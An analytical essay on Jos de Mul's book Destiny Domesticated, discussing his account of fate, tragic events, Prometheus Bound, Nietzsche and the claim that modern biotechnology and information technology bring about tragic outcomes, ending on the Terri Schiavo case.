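# Jos de Mul's "Destiny Domesticated": tragedy reborn out of the spirit of technology

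## The book, its terms and its three attitudes to fate

Jos de Mul's *Destiny Domesticated* is a work of philosophy about three ways people in the West have tried to tame fate. The Greeks of the tragic age affirmed fate heroically, Christians humbly accepted it as divine providence, and modern societies have set out to abolish it with technology. De Mul argues that the modern attempt has its own tragic dimension, because nobody fully controls the technology it depends on. His subtitle, *The Rebirth of Tragedy out of the Spirit of Technology*, plays on the title of Nietzsche's *The Birth of Tragedy out of the Spirit of Music* (1872).

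De Mul is a Dutch philosopher, born in 1956. Erasmus University Rotterdam's profile *Jos de Mul* lists him as professor of philosophical anthropology, the study of what a human being is, from 1994 to 2022. He first used the book's title for a chapter in a Dutch collection, *De domesticatie van het noodlot* (1994). He published the book, *De domesticatie van het noodlot*, in 2006, and SUNY Press published the English edition, *Destiny domesticated*, in 2014. The Dutch publisher Boom has a revised edition whose copyright line runs to 2025, but its "new" foreword is written from the standpoint of 2014, shortly after flight MH17 was shot down, so it doesn't address the technology of the 2020s.

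De Mul structures the book like a Greek play, with a *prologos* and an *exodos* around eight chapters. The first two chapters deal with fate and chance, the next three with politics, the possible return of tragedy and the art of suffering, and the last three with technology, parenthood and machines.

De Mul uses "fate" (*noodlot*) to mean what befalls people and what they can neither fully understand nor control, such as an incurable disease or an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. Fate can also come from within, as consuming jealousy does. Domesticating fate means making it bearable or harmless by any means, so a prayer of acceptance and a sea wall both count.

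### What makes an event tragic

De Mul uses the word "tragic" more strictly than journalists, who usually call a road accident tragic simply because somebody died. He distinguishes three senses. A tragic event (*tragiek*) is something that happens in a life, tragic awareness (*tragisch besef*) is the recognition that life contains such events, and tragedy (*tragedie*) is the art form that expresses this recognition. The three do not always occur together. Tragic characters and whole cultures tend to see what is happening to them only when the catastrophe is already under way. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction, because it allows De Mul to say that a culture can be full of tragic events yet unaware of them.

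De Mul works with four conditions for a tragic event: a catastrophic end, no way out, a free choice, and guilt. He illustrates the first with a police officer who fires a shot while arresting a bank robber. Nobody speaks of tragedy if the bullet breaks a window, but people are more inclined to if it puts a colleague in a wheelchair for life. Even then, the case is not tragic in the strict sense, because the officer could perhaps have prevented the accident by watching where his colleague stood.

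A parent who finds the house on fire and has time to save only one of two children is in a different position. Whichever child the parent saves, the other dies. Refusing to choose is also a fatal choice, because both children die if the parent stays outside, and all three die if the parent tries to save both. De Mul takes his description of this situation from the Dutch philosopher Ger Groot: the person has two obligations that exclude each other, neither outranks the other, and failing either one brings boundless guilt.

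Guilt in turn requires freedom, because someone with no choice cannot be guilty. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus kills his father and marries his mother, then blinds himself when he learns who they were. He could have refrained from the killing and the marriage, and would have if he had known. De Mul also cites William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp doctor forces a mother to choose which of her children may live. The doctor compels the choice, but she makes it, and she feels guilty for the rest of her life. For De Mul, a tragic event is one in which a person's freedom and fate coincide.

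The seemingly contradictory demands of "no way out" and "could have acted otherwise" are compatible in the burning house, where the parent is free to choose which child to save but cannot prevent one from dying. Oedipus does not fit this pattern, because he could have avoided each of his acts and lacked only knowledge. De Mul finds the inescapable element in the curse on his family, but this answer works only for people who believe in such curses. Anyone who wants to call a modern event tragic in the same way has to replace the curse with something else. This matters for technology, where people more often act without knowing what will follow than knowingly choose between two evils.

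The fourth condition is also less certain than it looks. De Mul writes that the parent takes an unbearable guilt upon himself, but the note on Styron refers to a *feeling* of guilt. A parent may feel guilty for life even if nobody could justly blame him. The weaker reading, that the parent feels guilty, is easier to defend and is enough to distinguish the burning house from a natural disaster.

### Necessity and chance

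If tragic events need both freedom and fate, it matters whether fate leaves room for freedom. Den Hoed (2016), in *De dynamiek tussen noodlot en toeval*, a bachelor's thesis that De Mul supervised, traces De Mul's answer through three Greek words. *Moira*, the oldest, is the share that an outside power allots to each person. In Homer even the gods are sometimes subject to it, and Hesiod turns it into three goddesses who spin, measure and cut every thread of life. *Heimarmenē* is the philosophers' word for fate, which Democritus and the later Stoics understood as a chain of causes in which each link follows necessarily from the one before. *Tuchē* first meant the stroke of a god, which took effect only through what a person willingly did, but by the Hellenistic period it meant sheer chance.

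The idea of fate therefore covers both what had to happen and what could just as well have gone differently, and De Mul keeps both meanings. He then sorts the meanings of chance in a chapter that opens under the heading "Who am I? What am I doing here?" This loosely repeats the words James Stockdale, a candidate for the American vice-presidency, used to introduce himself in a televised 1992 debate: "Who am I? Why am I here?" In his review *Jos de Mul, Destiny Domesticated*, Romele (2015) counts Stockdale's "tragicomic adventures" among the book's main examples.

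Accidental chance concerns properties. Aristotle distinguished a thing's essential properties from those it merely happens to have. An aircraft needs wings, for example, but the colour of its paint is accidental. Contingent chance concerns events and states of affairs. Something is contingent when it is the case but did not have to be. Den Hoed reports a further meaning, chance as the work of fate, which is something wholly unforeseen that human intervention cannot affect.

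De Mul connects this last meaning with two others. One is statistical chance. We can't predict a single throw of a die, but we can calculate how often a six will come up over many throws. Such figures are useful for large groups but are little help in predicting whether a particular smoker will get lung cancer. The other is the unintended result of a purposeful act. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market on an errand and meets someone who owes him money. The errand led to the meeting, but that wasn't its purpose. This meaning seems the closest of them all to technology, since people build a device for one purpose and then live with its other effects.

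Chance, in the sense of unpredictability, is compatible with strict necessity. De Mul illustrates this with chaos theory, in which a tiny initial difference in a fully determined system can grow until no finite observer can forecast the outcome. Contingency is a stronger notion because it requires that things could have gone otherwise, which a fully determined world rules out. Den Hoed goes further than De Mul and argues that fate reduces to chance in theory, since finite beings never see the whole and so cannot know that anything happens by necessity. Her premise shows only that people cannot establish necessity, not that there is none. She adds that people could not live with this reduction because they need events to mean something. De Mul himself warns against making either necessity or freedom absolute. His idea of the tragic depends on that warning, because nobody would be guilty if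 everything were necessary, and there would be no fate to collide with if everything were chance.

### Three ways to tame fate

On 4 October 1992 a Boeing 747 cargo aircraft of the Israeli airline El Al lost two engines and crashed into two blocks of flats in the Bijlmermeer, a district of Amsterdam. *El Al Flight 1862* gives the toll as 43 dead and 26 injured. De Mul's first chapter opens with this disaster and moves on to what he calls tragic, Christian and modern providence. The three attitudes are his, but the responses to the crash used here to illustrate them should not be read as his analysis.

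People with the Greek attitude affirm fate without expecting it to be just or to go away. Oedipus did not choose the curse, but he treats the deeds as his own. After the Bijlmer crash, someone with this attitude would mourn the dead publicly without asking what purpose their deaths served. An engineer or manager whose decisions had helped put the aircraft in the air might accept the outcome as his own, even if no court could hold him liable.

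A Christian who trusts in providence believes that events follow God's plan, including those that look like accidents to human beings. According to den Hoed, De Mul sees this as the sacred version of an old idea of necessity, and scientific determinism as the secular version. A believer in the Bijlmermeer could believe that the deaths were part of a plan no human being can understand, and that the dead would receive justice in the end. The crash would be just as terrible but no longer meaningless, and De Mul follows Nietzsche in thinking that people suffer more from the senselessness of pain than from pain itself.

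The modern attitude starts from the idea that chance is only a name for ignorance of causes. Once investigators know the causes, engineers and officials can remove them. Dutch politics after the crash illustrates this attitude. A parliamentary committee investigated the disaster, and one of its members told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that its only task had been to find out the truth. In a later debate there, the government spoke of drawing lessons for the future. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bijlmer Disaster*, the committee's 1999 report criticised the way the government had supplied information, but no political consequences followed, and many survivors and relatives remained unsatisfied. They may have wanted somebody to resign, so their dissatisfaction doesn't show that they missed the consolation of the older attitudes.

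Statistics are another modern way of domesticating such an event. *The Amsterdam Disaster* (Gliniecki, 1992) reported on the crash under a headline that called it "a million-to-one chance". The phrase was figurative, but if each flight did carry an independent risk of one in a million, the probability of at least one such crash in a million flights would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. An airline industry therefore has to take such crashes into account. The family whose flat the aircraft hits cannot explain their misfortune with this figure, just as an individual smoker cannot explain theirs with cancer statistics.

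It is doubtful that the crash was a tragic event in De Mul's strict sense. The residents suffered fate, but they had made no choice that led to the catastrophe. The people who built, maintained and flew the aircraft did make choices, but it remains to be shown that they could not have escaped the result. In the 2014 foreword, De Mul nevertheless names the Bijlmer disaster among his contemporary tragedies. There he defines tragedies more widely, as disasters that result from human miscalculation, blindness or hubris. Avoidable accidents easily meet this wider definition, so tragic events become much easier to find in modern life. But the definition omits the inescapability that distinguished the burning house from the stray bullet.

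In the foreword, De Mul also stretches the term "technology" to include "political technologies", by which he means everything people use to subdue fate. With so broad a term, a failed law or welfare service can count as a technological tragedy. His claim about technology has more content when it concerns machines, medicine and computers.

### Steiner's thesis and De Mul's answer

De Mul argues throughout against the literary critic George Steiner, whose *The Death of Tragedy* appeared in 1961. Steiner held that both the art form and the awareness behind it had died. De Mul sets out this reasoning in *Prometheus Unbound*, an English article with the same subtitle as the book, in a part called *The Christian and Modern Abolition/Suppression of Tragedy*. For Steiner, a tragic person is broken by forces that he cannot fully understand and that rational prudence cannot overcome. If the causes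 of a conflict are temporal and "technical or social means" can resolve it, a playwright may produce serious drama but not tragedy.

Christianity ended this view of life by promising compensation. The Bible has its tragic moments, among them Job's trials and Jesus's fear on the cross that his Father has abandoned him, but these stories do not end in suffering. On Steiner's account, tragedy revived briefly in the age of Shakespeare and Racine, when Christianity had lost its unquestioned authority and no reasonable alternative had yet arrived. People then came to believe that science could explain the world and technology could rearrange it. Modern optimists kept the Christian faith in a happy ending but expected it within history. De Mul adds that Marxism, fascism and liberalism all promised future happiness, and that this outlook belongs to comedy.

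Steiner's condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because "can resolve" has two possible meanings. If it means "could in principle have resolved", De Mul's clearest example is not a tragedy, since a smoke alarm might have saved both children in the burning house and spared the parent the dilemma. Every invention would also shrink the domain of the tragic. De Mul therefore needs "can resolve" to mean "can resolve for this person at this moment", which makes the parent's choice tragic whatever engineers may later invent.

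Other critics answer Steiner by pointing to the new forms that tragedy has taken since the Greeks. De Mul concedes more to him. He agrees that people who see suffering as a technical problem will not perceive anything tragic in it and will respond with more technology and politics. But he denies that tragic events have stopped happening. He argues that the tragic has reappeared in the domain "in which we thought fate had been abolished", and that it is reborn in modern technology. He calls this a repetition with a difference, because it happens in a culture that is no longer Greek.

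The thesis is both that technology causes tragic events and that it can make people aware of tragedy again. Romele quotes the English edition's claim that modern technology has all the elements needed "to reawaken tragic awareness", which could be true even if most people still lack that awareness. Evidence that technology causes tragic events would not show that anyone recognises them as tragic. Showing that technology escapes control would not be enough to show that it causes tragic events, because a machine can fail and kill people without anyone having faced a choice like the parent's or acted in ignorance like Oedipus. De Mul needs cases in which people use technology freely and for good reasons, and that use leads them into a catastrophe they could not have escaped.

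## What De Mul takes from Greek tragedy and from Nietzsche

De Mul takes his model of technology from *Prometheus Bound*, a Greek tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus. He discusses the play in the book's prologue and, in much the same words, in the second part of his English article, also titled *Prometheus Bound*. In the play he finds a modern counterpart to the curse on Oedipus, which is that people can't live without technology and can't foresee everything it will do.

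### The theft and the list of arts

De Mul first retells the myth behind the play. The Titan Prometheus, whose name means "one who thinks ahead", makes human beings out of clay. His brother Epimetheus, "one who thinks afterwards", hands out the powers that mortal creatures need to survive and has none left when he comes to humans. Zeus refuses to help, so Prometheus steals fire from Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, and technical knowledge from Athena. Zeus takes the fire back, and when Prometheus steals it again, Zeus has Hephaestus chain him to a rock at the end of the earth.

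De Mul notes that he mainly follows Hesiod and Plato here. Epimetheus's blunder comes from Plato's *Protagoras* and does not occur in the tragedy. According to Cowan's summary in *The Promethean Technology*, Prometheus instead acts there because Zeus is disgusted with humanity and plans to wipe it out. So when De Mul later relies on the idea that humans are born deficient and must make up for it with tools, he draws more on Plato than on the tragedy.

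The play opens with Hephaestus chaining Prometheus to a rock under the watch of Kratos (Force) and Bia (Violence). Little happens after that except that visitors come to the rock, among them the sea god Oceanus, his daughters, who form the chorus, and Io, a mortal woman in the shape of a cow. They pity Prometheus and advise him to submit, but he answers that he cares "less than nothing" for Zeus. De Mul thinks that Athenians who had recently got rid of their own tyrants would have heard a political message in this. He is at least as interested in the long speech in which Prometheus defends his theft.

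Prometheus says that before he helped people, they looked without seeing and lived like ants in sunless holes. They had no houses, no carpentry and no way to tell when winter or spring was coming. He taught them to read the rising and setting of the stars, to count, and to write, so that they could remember everything. He yoked oxen to take over the heaviest work, harnessed horses and invented the sailing ship. He showed them how to mix medicines and where to find bronze, iron, silver and gold. He concludes that every human art (*technē*) comes from him. De Mul reads the speech as expressing the playwright's own admiration for what people can do.

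Prometheus also claims, between medicine and metals in his list of arts, to have taught people to foretell the future from dreams, the flight of birds and the entrails of sacrificed animals. De Mul argues that technical skill depends on foresight, and divination is the only art on the list that consists entirely of foresight. The passage would have helped him, but he leaves it out of his long quotation.

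### Master and slave

De Mul finds two ironies in the speech. First, Prometheus praises the technical arts while those same arts hold him to the rock. Hephaestus works in metal, and early in the play Kratos urges him to hammer a steel wedge through Prometheus's chest. Second, the leader of the chorus interrupts to compare Prometheus with a bad doctor who has fallen ill and can't find his own cure, and the next art Prometheus boasts of is medicine.

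De Mul treats the Greek gods as a projection of how the tragedians saw people, so Prometheus stands for inventive humanity. People use technology to free themselves from their natural weaknesses, but this brings "a new, eternal servitude", and more ingenuity won't release them. They are both technology's masters and its slaves. In a note to the book, De Mul defends the projection by pointing to ancient sources in which Prometheus was born mortal and took over the immortality of the wounded centaur Chiron.

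Cowan reads the play differently, stressing that its hero is a god and that it traces tragic suffering to a divine origin, not merely a human one. But even readers who accept the projection may doubt De Mul's interpretation of the chains. Hephaestus chains Prometheus unwillingly, on the orders of a stronger god. Prometheus suffers because an enemy has used a craft against him, not because he has come to depend on it or lost control of it. The scene shows how a tyrant can use metalwork, whereas De Mul needs an example of people losing control of their own tools. The chorus leader's doctor comes closer, since his skill fails him in his own case, but he is helpless rather than enslaved.

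### Blind hope

De Mul also claims that people have to intervene in the world without being able to foresee the results. Technical intervention requires predicting its effects, so Prometheus gave humans foresight along with the arts. Foresight is an awkward gift for mortals, because it would also show them when and how they will die. De Mul compares it with a "gene passport" that tells its owner which disease to expect. He concedes in a note that genes alone seldom allow such a forecast, but says the question is whether anyone would want to know.

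Prometheus solves the problem by taking away people's foreknowledge of their doom and giving them "blind hopes" instead. De Mul calls this a "blessed illusion", a phrase he borrows from the French classicist Jean-Pierre Vernant. People still know that they will die, but they are no longer tormented by knowing when and how. According to De Mul, this also means that they can't fully grasp the consequences of what they do. Animals have no hope because they are wholly subject to nature, and an all-knowing god would not need it. Humans are in between, because they can act on nature but can't foresee where their actions will end.

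De Mul departs from the play by having technical skill bring unwelcome foreknowledge, which hope then cures. In the play, mortals could foresee their doom before they had any technology. Prometheus mentions blind hope in verses 248 to 250, then adds that he gave people fire as well, and lists the arts nearly two hundred lines later.

De Mul infers from people's inability to foresee their own death that they can't foresee all the consequences of their actions. This inference is better than it first looks, since someone who could foresee all those consequences would presumably also foresee their own death. But it shows only that people's foresight is incomplete somewhere, and De Mul needs it to be incomplete about what technologies do. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold without knowing when they will die.

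Limited foresight would not be tragic if people could simply stop intervening. De Mul argues that they can't, because human beings are "artificial by nature", a phrase he takes from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, and so have no option but to use technology. This necessity is his replacement for the curse on Oedipus's family. It holds for technology as a whole, since no human group lives without tools, clothing or fire, but not for any particular technology. A society that can't give up tools can still reject a certain drug or reactor. If it adopts one and disaster follows, the general need for tools does not make that disaster inescapable. De Mul would have to show in each case that going without the technology was not a real option.

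Prometheus is a poor example of someone who acts blindly, because he says early in the play that he knew what was coming. He also knows that a descendant of Io will free him and that Zeus's throne will be threatened. He resembles the parent at the burning house, who sees what will be lost and must choose anyway. The mortals, with their blind hopes, resemble Oedipus. De Mul's two claims therefore come from different characters, and a modern user of technology may fit one claim but not the other.

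### The Ode to Man and two modern pairings

In his sixth chapter, De Mul discusses a second Greek text on technology, the first song of the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, known as the Ode to Man. The chorus begins by saying that many things are *deinos*, which means both "wonderful" and "terrible", and that nothing is more so than man. Man crosses the sea in winter, wears down the earth with his ploughs, traps birds and fish, tames the horse and the bull, and has taught himself to speak and to live in cities. He has found ways to escape incurable diseases, but not death.

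De Mul remarks that almost every reference to the gods has gone from the ode, which he takes as support for his human reading of Prometheus. In Sophocles, people invent the arts themselves, and nobody steals them from heaven. The gods return at the end, when the chorus sings that human skill leads sometimes to evil and sometimes to good, and that a man stands high in his city if he respects its laws and the justice he has sworn by the gods. On this view, the danger lies in how people use their skill, which law and piety might correct, rather than in results that nobody could foresee. The ode becomes darker within the play, where King Creon forbids the burial of Polynices, who died attacking his own city, and Polynices' sister Antigone buries him. Creon stands by the law of the city and Antigone by the law of the gods, and together they bring about three deaths.

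De Mul pairs this play with the Dutch crisis of November 2004, when Mohammed B., a young Islamist, murdered the film-maker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam. Van Gogh had made a short film critical of Islam with Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a member of parliament born in Somalia. The Flemish critic Jans reports De Mul's casting in *Onmogelijke herhaling*, an essay on modern versions of Greek tragedy. Hirsi Ali is Antigone, an orthodox imam is Creon, and Van Gogh and his murderer are the two brothers who die fighting each other. The mayor of Amsterdam, Job Cohen, who called on the city to hold together, is the blind seer Tiresias, and the Dutch press is the chorus.

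The casting fits only partly. De Mul wants to show that Hirsi Ali, like Antigone, is neither clearly guilty nor clearly innocent. But Sophocles' Antigone defies the state in the name of religion, and De Mul's own prologue calls her a fundamentalist. In his Dutch version, a critic of religious authority has Antigone's part and a religious authority has Creon's. Jans compares this with *Antigone voilée*, a play by the Belgian writer François Ost in which Antigone is Aïcha, a Muslim schoolgirl who puts on a headscarf in defiance of her headmaster and starves herself to death. If Antigone can be either Hirsi Ali or a girl in a headscarf, people can't learn from Sophocles' plot how to understand the Dutch conflict, though it can remind them that each side may have a claim. Jans wonders whether such transpositions are superficial and leaves the question open.

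Jans's essay also borrows a distinction from the German theatre scholar Hans-Thies Lehmann, who separates a conflict model of tragedy from a transgression model. In the conflict model, two incompatible values collide, as they do in *Antigone*. In the transgression model, which Jans connects with *Prometheus*, people come to ruin because they are driven to overstep limits. The burning house fits the conflict model, but De Mul's account of technology mostly follows the transgression model, so he can't rely on the burning house to show what is tragic about machines.

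In his seventh chapter, De Mul connects Euripides' *Medea* with the death of the Dutch toddler Savanna. Medea kills her own children to hurt their father, Jason, who has left her for another woman. De Mul observes that the gods hardly matter in this play because Euripides has moved the struggle between freedom and fate inside the person. Medea knows that what she is about to do is evil and says that her rage is stronger than her reasoning. De Mul's warning against making either necessity or freedom absolute, which den Hoed quotes, comes from this chapter. Applied to a parent who harms a child, the warning rules out concluding either that she was only the product of her circumstances or that her circumstances had nothing to do with it. De Mul uses Medea and Antigone to support his wider claim that Greek plots recur in modern life, but he draws no conclusions about machines from either.

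### Nietzsche's theory of tragedy

De Mul also draws on *The Birth of Tragedy*, in which Nietzsche explained Greek tragedy by two forces named after gods. The Apollonian force creates images, clear outlines and separate individuals, as dreams and sculpture do. The Dionysian force works through intoxication and music, and dissolves the boundaries between people.

The bachelor's thesis *Tragische tragedietragiek*, by in ’t Veld, shows how much of this rests on Schopenhauer. Schopenhauer held that the separate things people perceive are only appearances of a single will, a blind and purposeless drive. He thought music expresses this will more directly than any picture can. He recommended turning away from the will, whereas Nietzsche wanted people to surrender to it but thought nobody could bear to face it undisguised. Greek tragedy made it bearable. A chorus of satyrs sang and danced in honour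 of Dionysus, and its music took visible form in the heroes and events on the stage.

Nietzsche blamed Euripides and Socrates for the death of Greek tragedy. Euripides drove out the music and put characters on the stage who resembled the spectators and could argue well. Socrates contributed the belief behind the change, that reason can fully understand existence and even correct it. Technology fits easily into this account, because people who think existence can be corrected will look for the means to do so. De Mul accepts much of the diagnosis and speaks of "a fatal overdose of technical rationality and optimism".

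Nietzsche expected tragedy to return through German music, above all in Richard Wagner's operas. The title page of the first edition of his first book, *The Birth of Tragedy*, showed Prometheus freed from his chains, partly as a tribute to Wagner. Nietzsche soon fell out with Wagner, and in 1886 he called the book questionable.

Nietzsche had already linked Prometheus with the dangers of knowledge, so De Mul could draw on an existing connection to technology. Nietzsche contrasts the "glory of passivity" in Oedipus with the "glory of action" in Prometheus, and writes that anyone who uses knowledge to destroy nature must suffer nature's dissolution in himself. He reads the fire myth as saying that people win the best things they have through a crime and then have to accept the suffering that follows.

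### The technician in place of the artist

De Mul changes Nietzsche's theory by moving the rebirth of tragedy from art to technology and replacing the artist with the technician.

De Mul explains the first change by saying that a romantic preoccupation with art misled Nietzsche. The criticism has some force. Brouwer, in *Tragedy from Romanticism onward*, says the Romantics treated tragic art as a remedy for all social and political problems, and Wagner's operas did not solve them. But Nietzsche was predicting the return of an art form and the culture that would sustain it, while De Mul is talking about tragic events and, more tentatively, people's awareness of them. Both could therefore be right, or both wrong. A nuclear accident, for example, would not count against Nietzsche's prediction.

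For the second change, De Mul applies Nietzsche's description of the tragic artist to technology almost phrase by phrase. Nietzsche wrote of artistic powers that burst out of nature itself and use the human artist as their medium. De Mul writes of technical powers that "break loose from nature itself" and carry people along, since people are artificial by nature. In this "orgiastic union of man and machine", he writes, human beings stop being technicians and become instruments of "techno-Dionysian" powers. He means that technology has come to behave like a system that drives itself, so nobody stands outside it and directs it, however much engineers may feel that they do.

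The comparison conflicts with De Mul's own idea of a tragic event, because the Dionysian force dissolves the individual and leaves nobody to choose freely or become guilty. Technicians who are merely instruments bear no guilt. De Mul sees this danger and immediately qualifies the comparison. He writes that people are still at the steering wheel, must make choices, and should take responsibility for where technology goes, although it would be an illusion to think that they could fully steer it or stop it. This position is more moderate and more plausible. Read this way, "techno-Dionysian" is a vivid name for the limits of human control. In 't Veld raises a related objection to Nietzsche himself, arguing that something can be tragic only in the light of justice, which a purely Dionysian world does not contain.

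Nietzsche's theory also has an Apollonian half, which is harder to find in De Mul's version. For Nietzsche, tragedy needed both the Dionysian force and the images on the stage that made it bearable to look at. Technology may supply overwhelming powers, but it doesn't supply a form in which people can contemplate them, and De Mul leaves that task to art.

De Mul also disagrees with Nietzsche about Euripides. Nietzsche blamed Euripides for killing tragedy, while De Mul builds a chapter on his *Medea*. Euripides suits a theory of modern tragedy because his characters' own passions are enough to ruin them, without angry gods. The choice also has a precedent in Aristotle, who called Euripides the most tragic of the poets.

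### Prometheus unbound

*Prometheus Bound* was probably one of a set of connected plays. Only about forty verses of the sequel, *Prometheus Unbound*, survive, and still less is known of *Prometheus the Fire-Bringer*, which De Mul places third. From hints in the surviving play, De Mul pieces together a plot with a happy ending, on which he comments, "All's well that ends well". The tyrant Zeus grows wise and mild. Heracles, a descendant of Io, shoots the eagle that tears at Prometheus's liver, and Zeus agrees to release the prisoner. In return, Prometheus reveals that the sea nymph Thetis, whom Zeus desires, will bear a son mightier than his father. Prometheus then receives a cult of his own in Attica, the region around Athens.

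The story that De Mul treats as the Greek tragedy of technology seems to have ended happily, which fits poorly with his view that faith in a happy ending belongs to comedy. He could reply that Aeschylus' *Oresteia* also ends in a settlement and that everyone still calls it tragic. Prometheus also suffers for thirty thousand years first, and the settlement does not undo that. Still, a negotiated peace between Zeus and Prometheus suggests that their conflict had a political solution, while De Mul says that the servitude the conflict symbolises has no technical one. Both can be true, but then the trilogy leaves room for people to free themselves by some means other than ingenuity.

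De Mul reverses the meaning of the sequel when he applies it to history. In the lost play, the unbinding of Prometheus seems to have been the moment of reconciliation. For De Mul it is where the trouble starts, and it stands for the growth of science and machinery since the sixteenth century, especially the steam engine, which changed work, housing, politics and people's picture of the world within decades.

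De Mul contrasts two Romantic versions of the Prometheus story, one by Percy Bysshe Shelley and one by his wife, Mary Shelley. In his verse drama *Prometheus Unbound*, Percy made the Titan a symbol of the wisdom that could unite the earth in "one brotherhood". He disliked the idea of Prometheus making peace with his oppressor, so he had the tyrant fall. De Mul points out that the people in the poem do wrong only out of ignorance, which makes it closer to Socrates than to the tragedians.

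Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818 and called her scientist the modern Prometheus. Victor Frankenstein brings a body made from corpses to life, is horrified by its looks and runs away. The creature later kills several of the people he loves. De Mul takes the novel as an early statement of the theme that technology lets people use forces they can hardly contain. The novel may not meet his strict conditions for a tragic event, because the creature does not seem evil when it first opens its eyes, and Victor could have stayed and looked after it. Victor's story does fit the looser definition in the 2014 foreword.

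Many modern scholars question whether Aeschylus wrote *Prometheus Bound*, mainly because of its metre, vocabulary and style, and some date it after his death in 456 BC. If they are right, De Mul can't speak of Aeschylus' admiration for technology or be sure how recently the first audience had escaped from tyranny. His attempt to reconstruct the sequels would also be shakier. The parts of his argument that rest on the lines about the arts, the doctor and blind hope would not be affected, because those lines are the same whoever wrote them.

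De Mul writes in the prologue that his examples, both the plays and the modern cases, are more than illustrations, because the tragic appears only in particular events and people have to tell stories about what they can't explain or control. That is a good reason to tell stories with care, but it doesn't make *Prometheus Bound* evidence about modern technology. His claims that people depend on tools and can't foresee all their effects would be just as true without the play.

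De Mul says he chose the word "rebirth" because it recalls the view of technology in classical tragedy, so he has to show that the Greeks already saw technical power as both splendid and dangerous. Prometheus's list of arts, his chaining and the Ode to Man in *Antigone* are good evidence of this, but they don't show that the Greeks thought technology itself had escaped human control.

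## How biotechnology and information technology lead to tragic outcomes

De Mul argues that people have largely lost control of modern technology, because they can't foresee its effects and because competition stops them from giving it up. He makes most of this argument in the last part of his English article. Each step of it is fairly modest, and his conclusion that technology now affects people much as fate did depends on all of them.

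### From limited foresight to a system without an aim

Technical action needs more foresight than people have, as the myth of blind hope suggests. De Mul concludes from *Prometheus Bound* that those who intervene in nature anyway are "in permanent danger". For example, builders all over the world used asbestos as a miracle material, as Grossarth and Grunwald (2026) recall in *Tragedies of Technology*. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears only decades after someone has inhaled the fibres, so a great many people had been exposed before doctors could count the victims.

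De Mul also thinks people overestimate what an exponential development will do in the short term and greatly underestimate it in the long term. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while people expect it to grow by 20 a year. After five years they expect 101 and get 32. After ten years they expect 201 and get 1,024. Someone who knows the doubling time can calculate this growth in advance, but not the kind of effect it will have. For example, nobody could have worked out from the growing power of steam engines that they would help to create new social classes and conflicts between them.

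De Mul then moves from single technologies to the system that produces them. Scientists discover laws of nature, engineers apply them, and capitalist firms pay for the results and compete ever faster. Everyone involved may act rationally, yet nobody has chosen where the system is going. For example, a chemist, a car maker and an oil company can all do their work well without anyone deciding how warm the climate should become. De Mul calls this a combination of "micro-rationality with macro-irrationality".

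The Flemish philosopher Etienne Vermeersch had already made the same analysis in *De ogen van de panda*, an essay on the environment first published in 1988. In the foreword to the second edition, Vermeersch (2010) names three irrational features of the system: it has no overall goal, means turn into ends, and it expands without limit on a finite earth. But he doesn't draw a tragic conclusion. He thinks people can reverse these tendencies by changing how they produce and consume, and according to *Philosophy and Science*, an English account of his work, he wanted to persuade them by rational argument. The system's lack of an overall goal therefore doesn't by itself make it inescapable.

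De Mul gives two reasons why people carry on despite their unease. They don't want to lose a level of wealth and security that feudal rulers never had, and anyone who stops would lose out to competitors. De Mul writes that other economies must imitate the capitalist system and that whoever opposes it "will perish in this competition". Suppose two countries can each adopt a risky technology that makes its users richer and stronger. Each has good reason to adopt it whatever the other does, even if both would be safer without it. But the two could still agree by treaty not to adopt it. Governments made a similar agreement in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and their countries survived phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

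De Mul's better argument for inescapability is that earlier interventions create problems that people can only manage by intervening again. He lists population growth, damage to the climate and ecosystems, and new biological and computer viruses, and says that people are "simply forced" to play God, however badly equipped they are for it. Synthetic ammonia fits this pattern. The German chemists Haber and Bosch made it possible to fight hunger with industrially produced fertiliser. As Grossarth and Grunwald point out, humanity came to depend on industrial nitrogen, which takes a lot of energy to make and has altered soils and waters. Even a worldwide treaty could not end this dependence quickly without causing famine.

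De Mul says that technology's autonomy "should not be taken too literally", because people have so far designed, made and used every technology. He does not go as far as technological determinists, who hold that people will sooner or later do whatever is technically possible. But he argues that people's intentional actions have side effects they can neither predict nor control, and that these give technology "a fate-like character". This is a reasonable use of his definition of fate, though the weather also meets that definition. He still needs particular cases to connect fate to tragedy.

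### The gene passport

De Mul expects biotechnology and information technology to change life even more than the Industrial Revolution did, because people will use them to work on the human body and mind. The gene passport from his discussion of blind hope is a useful test case for his four conditions for a tragic event, although he doesn't apply them to it himself.

Huntington's disease comes closest to what de Mul means by a tragic outcome. A single faulty gene causes this fatal brain disease, and each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. The outcome is catastrophic, and doctors cannot yet cure it. But carriers did not choose their genes and are not guilty of having them, so the illness is a matter of fate rather than a tragic event.

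A genetic test adds a choice for a woman whose father had the disease. She can find out whether she carries the gene, and perhaps lose her hope of a long life, or she can remain ignorant. Neither decision causes the disease, so she still has nothing to feel guilty about. That changes if she has a child without taking the test. The child then has a one in four chance of inheriting the gene (½ × ½), and she could have known more. Even so, she can avoid passing on the gene by having embryos tested before a pregnancy begins or by not having children.

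Huntington's is unusual because most common diseases, as De Mul concedes, also depend on environment and habits such as diet and smoking. This can make a prediction either less tragic or more tragic. A person who learns of a slightly raised risk of heart disease can stop smoking, which is not tragic. A woman with a high but uncertain risk of breast cancer has a harder choice. If she has her healthy breasts removed, she will never know whether she needed the operation. If she waits, she may die of a cancer she could have prevented, or she may stay healthy. Because she has to act on partial knowledge, her position is closer to De Mul's idea of the tragic than that of someone who knows that an incurable disease is coming.

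### Terri Schiavo

Life support is a stronger case. In his 2014 foreword, de Mul counts the fate of "comatose patients" such as the American Terri Schiavo among his contemporary tragedies, and Romele lists the lawsuit about her among the book's main examples. The courts accepted that she was in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show no awareness. Her parents fought to keep her alive. According to *A matter of life and death* (2005), a comment in a biology journal, her doctors removed her feeding tube at the request of her husband, Michael, who said he was carrying out her wishes. She died thirteen days later, on 31 March 2005, aged 41.

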